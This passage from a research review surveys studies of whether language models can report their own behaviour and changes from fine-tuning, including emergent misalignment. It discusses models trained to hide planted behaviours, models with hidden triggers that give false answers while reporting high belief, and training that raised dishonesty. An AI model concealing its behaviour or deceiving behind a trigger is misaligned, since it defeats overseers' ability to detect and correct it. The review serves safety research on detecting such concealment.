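Here *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results. The ceiling *c* is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach, given the noise in the measurements. In the capability test, *r* averaged 0.83. If *c* were 0.85, the share would be 1 − (0.83 / 0.85)², or about 5%. The researchers estimate about 4%, compared with about 97% in the tests of whether agents break a company's rules.

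On this test, a model with perfect self-knowledge would hardly outperform one that knew only which subjects are hard for AI in general, so the failure to find self-knowledge is weak evidence that models lack it. The test also used averages for whole subjects, so it couldn't show whether a model can tell which particular law questions it will get wrong.

The results are more informative for behaviour that differs more between models. Even there, some tests involve long interactions, and a model given only the opening may be unable to predict the rest.

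### Training a model on its own record

Developers could try to teach a model about itself by fine-tuning it on records of its behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar did with four models. They trained each model to predict how much more often it endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no", a quirk that varies between models. The models learned to predict this well, even for kinds of question left out of training. The correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.76 to 0.95 in Gemma 4 31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

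The training also changed the behaviour being predicted. The size of the quirk shifted by an average of 0.05 in Gemma and 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B. A model trained on a record of its earlier behaviour may therefore partly describe how it used to behave. Another round of measurement and training could correct this, but could also change the behaviour again.

In a different experiment, models learned from 30,000 examples to predict features of their own next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but it hardly got better at describing its general tendencies (the correlation was 0.18 before training and 0.19 afterwards).

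### Do the findings conflict?

The two main results measure different things. Vaugrante and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 when comparing overall levels of harmfulness between models, while Blandfort and Pawar found one of 0.04 when comparing situations within each model. A model that correctly says it gives harmful answers 70% of the time, but gives the same figure for every situation, would contribute to a high correlation in the first study and score zero in the second.

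The size of the change may also matter. A large shift in character could be easy to report even if the small differences between ordinary models are not. Blandfort and Pawar's main results can't test this hypothesis because their twelve models were all standard releases. Weckauff and colleagues' results count against its simplest form, since their model trained on bad security advice was among the most harmful but always chose the safe description. Perhaps a shift is easy to report only if it changes the kind of assistant the model takes itself to be.

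A misaligned model might also rate itself as harmful only because it would rate all AI assistants that way, in which case its answer would reflect a darker view of AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar used a question about AI in general as a control. Neither of the self-assessment studies included this question, but it would be simple to add.

Some of the difference probably comes from how much the questions reveal about the behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted various behaviours in models, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, and asked general questions about anything unusual the models did. Qwen3 models of all sizes named the planted behaviour less than 10% of the time. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, by contrast, the question pointed the models to lotteries.

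The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter on many fine-tuned models whose planted behaviours were known, so that adding it to a new model would make that model describe its own behaviour. With the adapter, the rate rose to 37.7% in the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% in the largest. The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models that developers had trained to hide what they did.

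These behaviours were not in the adapter's training data, so the fine-tuned weights must have contained information about them. The models may not have been able to use that information without the adapter, though. Training the adapter may have uncovered an ability they already had, or it may have created a new one.

### Does a model's picture of itself affect its conduct?

If emergent misalignment disturbs a model's sense of what it is, strengthening that sense might protect the model. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They first found that fine-tuning on harmful or odd data usually disrupted the models' identity. Many of the fine-tuned models gave inconsistent answers to "Who are you?", and nearly all became little better than chance at telling their own writing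 from another model's.

The researchers then trained models on 2,000 examples to tell their own summaries of news articles from Claude's. In a GPT-4.1 model that had learned to express unpopular tastes in art, this cut average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general exam questions worked just as well, so the improvement didn't depend on the model learning about itself.

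Self-recognition training differed more from the other methods when it came before the harmful training. In GPT-4.1, it was the only one of the four methods that reduced later misalignment on every measure. In the other two models, it never substantially increased misalignment, whereas training on correct financial and medical advice made Qwen more misaligned once it was trained on risky financial advice.

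The strongest evidence about cause comes from the opposite treatment, in which Tagade and colleagues gave models the same summaries but labelled one of each pair at random as the model's own. This "identity-confusion" training increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed, whether it came before or after the harmful data. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers couldn't measure them. They conclude that in emergent misalignment the model's usual character breaks down, rather than the model adopting a consistent evil one.

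Changing self-recognition changed behavior, which is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation. But about half of the random labels were false, and false labels might do harm regardless of subject. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems that contained nothing harmful. As the training answers became more wrong, the model's rate of misaligned answers on unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. Tagade and colleagues compared identity confusion with the harmful training alone. A better control would use random labels on a task unrelated to identity, such as counting words.

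The explanation also doesn't cover every case. GPT-4.1 still named itself correctly after training on insecure code, and treatments aimed at its self-image worked less well in that case. In Weckauff and colleagues' study, Qwen also kept describing itself as safe after training on insecure code.

Truthfulness and general conduct may recover differently. After self-recognition training, the repaired GPT-4.1 still got 25% of the questions about common misconceptions wrong, compared with 12–15% after the other three treatments. Restoring the model's usual character removed most of the hostility but a smaller share of the false answers.

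### Can a model report a change in what it knows?

Some experiments have asked models what they learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on 100 invented news stories about a single event, then asked each copy which headline it had been trained on. As in the work on planted behaviours, they trained an adapter on most of the copies and tested it on 100 others. The adapter recovered the headlines better than asking the model directly or summarising a story it was asked to write.

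This shows that a model can be made to report the content of new knowledge, but not that the ability is general. An adapter trained to report hidden topics was almost useless for reporting headlines, and vice versa.

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on the diaries of invented people, each with a random number of entries, and tested whether the models could recall all of a person's entries without adding any. Some could, if they were large enough and had enough training data. This suggests that those models had some sense of how much there was to recall, but the researchers didn't test whether they could report how their knowledge had changed.

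A model may also keep information about the true answers after it learns to give wrong ones. After Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B on wrong answers, it gave similarly wrong answers to new questions, but when it had to choose from a list, its probabilities still favoured the true answer. In another experiment with 12 false claims about recent events, models whose activations still favoured the truth more strongly were also more misaligned (*r* = 0.96). Putting each false claim in a coherent story made the model accept it more fully, and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims.

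The training also strengthened activations linked to dishonesty and overconfidence. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured these changes inside the model and didn't ask it to report them. A model in this state might be able to report that its answers had become unreliable, because it still has some information that contradicts them.

Other models might not be able to tell how they have changed. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually report low belief in a false answer when a prompt tells them to give one. But some models trained to answer falsely in response to a hidden trigger reported high belief in those answers. Fine-tuning can evidently change what a model reports believing as well as what it answers.

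The trivia models in Vaugrante and colleagues' study come closest to reporting a loss of reliability. After training on 800 wrong answers, the largest one rated itself at 0.56 or higher on every scale, including the one from honest to dishonest, where the original models had scored near 0. But rating itself dishonest is different from recognizing that it lacks knowledge. A model that guesses about stationmasters isn't lying, and nothing in its training data suggests a dishonest character.

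Training models to admit mistakes might help them tell how they have changed. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a dataset of 770 short conversations in which an assistant gives a right or wrong answer and then says truthfully whether it was right. The conversations cover only school-level facts, but training on them also made models more willing to admit hidden objectives, according to Weckauff and colleagues. Honesty about errors therefore seems to carry over to very different subjects, as the trait account predicts. This result doesn't show whether the training would make a model notice a new habit of guessing.

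A habit of guessing may be hard for a fine-tuned model to report. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's activations contain information about the reply it is about to give, and that training can teach the model to report this information. A tendency that shows up only across many situations isn't represented in any single reply, so the activations may contain no information about it. They offer this as a hypothesis. If it is right, a model could learn to say whether it knows a particular fact, as Park and colleagues' models did, and still be unable to say that it now guesses more often than before.

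A direct test would take a model that often abstains and fine-tune it on facts it doesn't know. Before and after the training, researchers would ask the model to estimate how many of 100 questions about obscure people it would decline to answer, and how many a typical AI assistant would decline. They would then count how many the model actually declined. If its estimate for itself fell along with its actual abstention rate, while its estimate for a typical assistant stayed the same, the model would have detected something about its own change.
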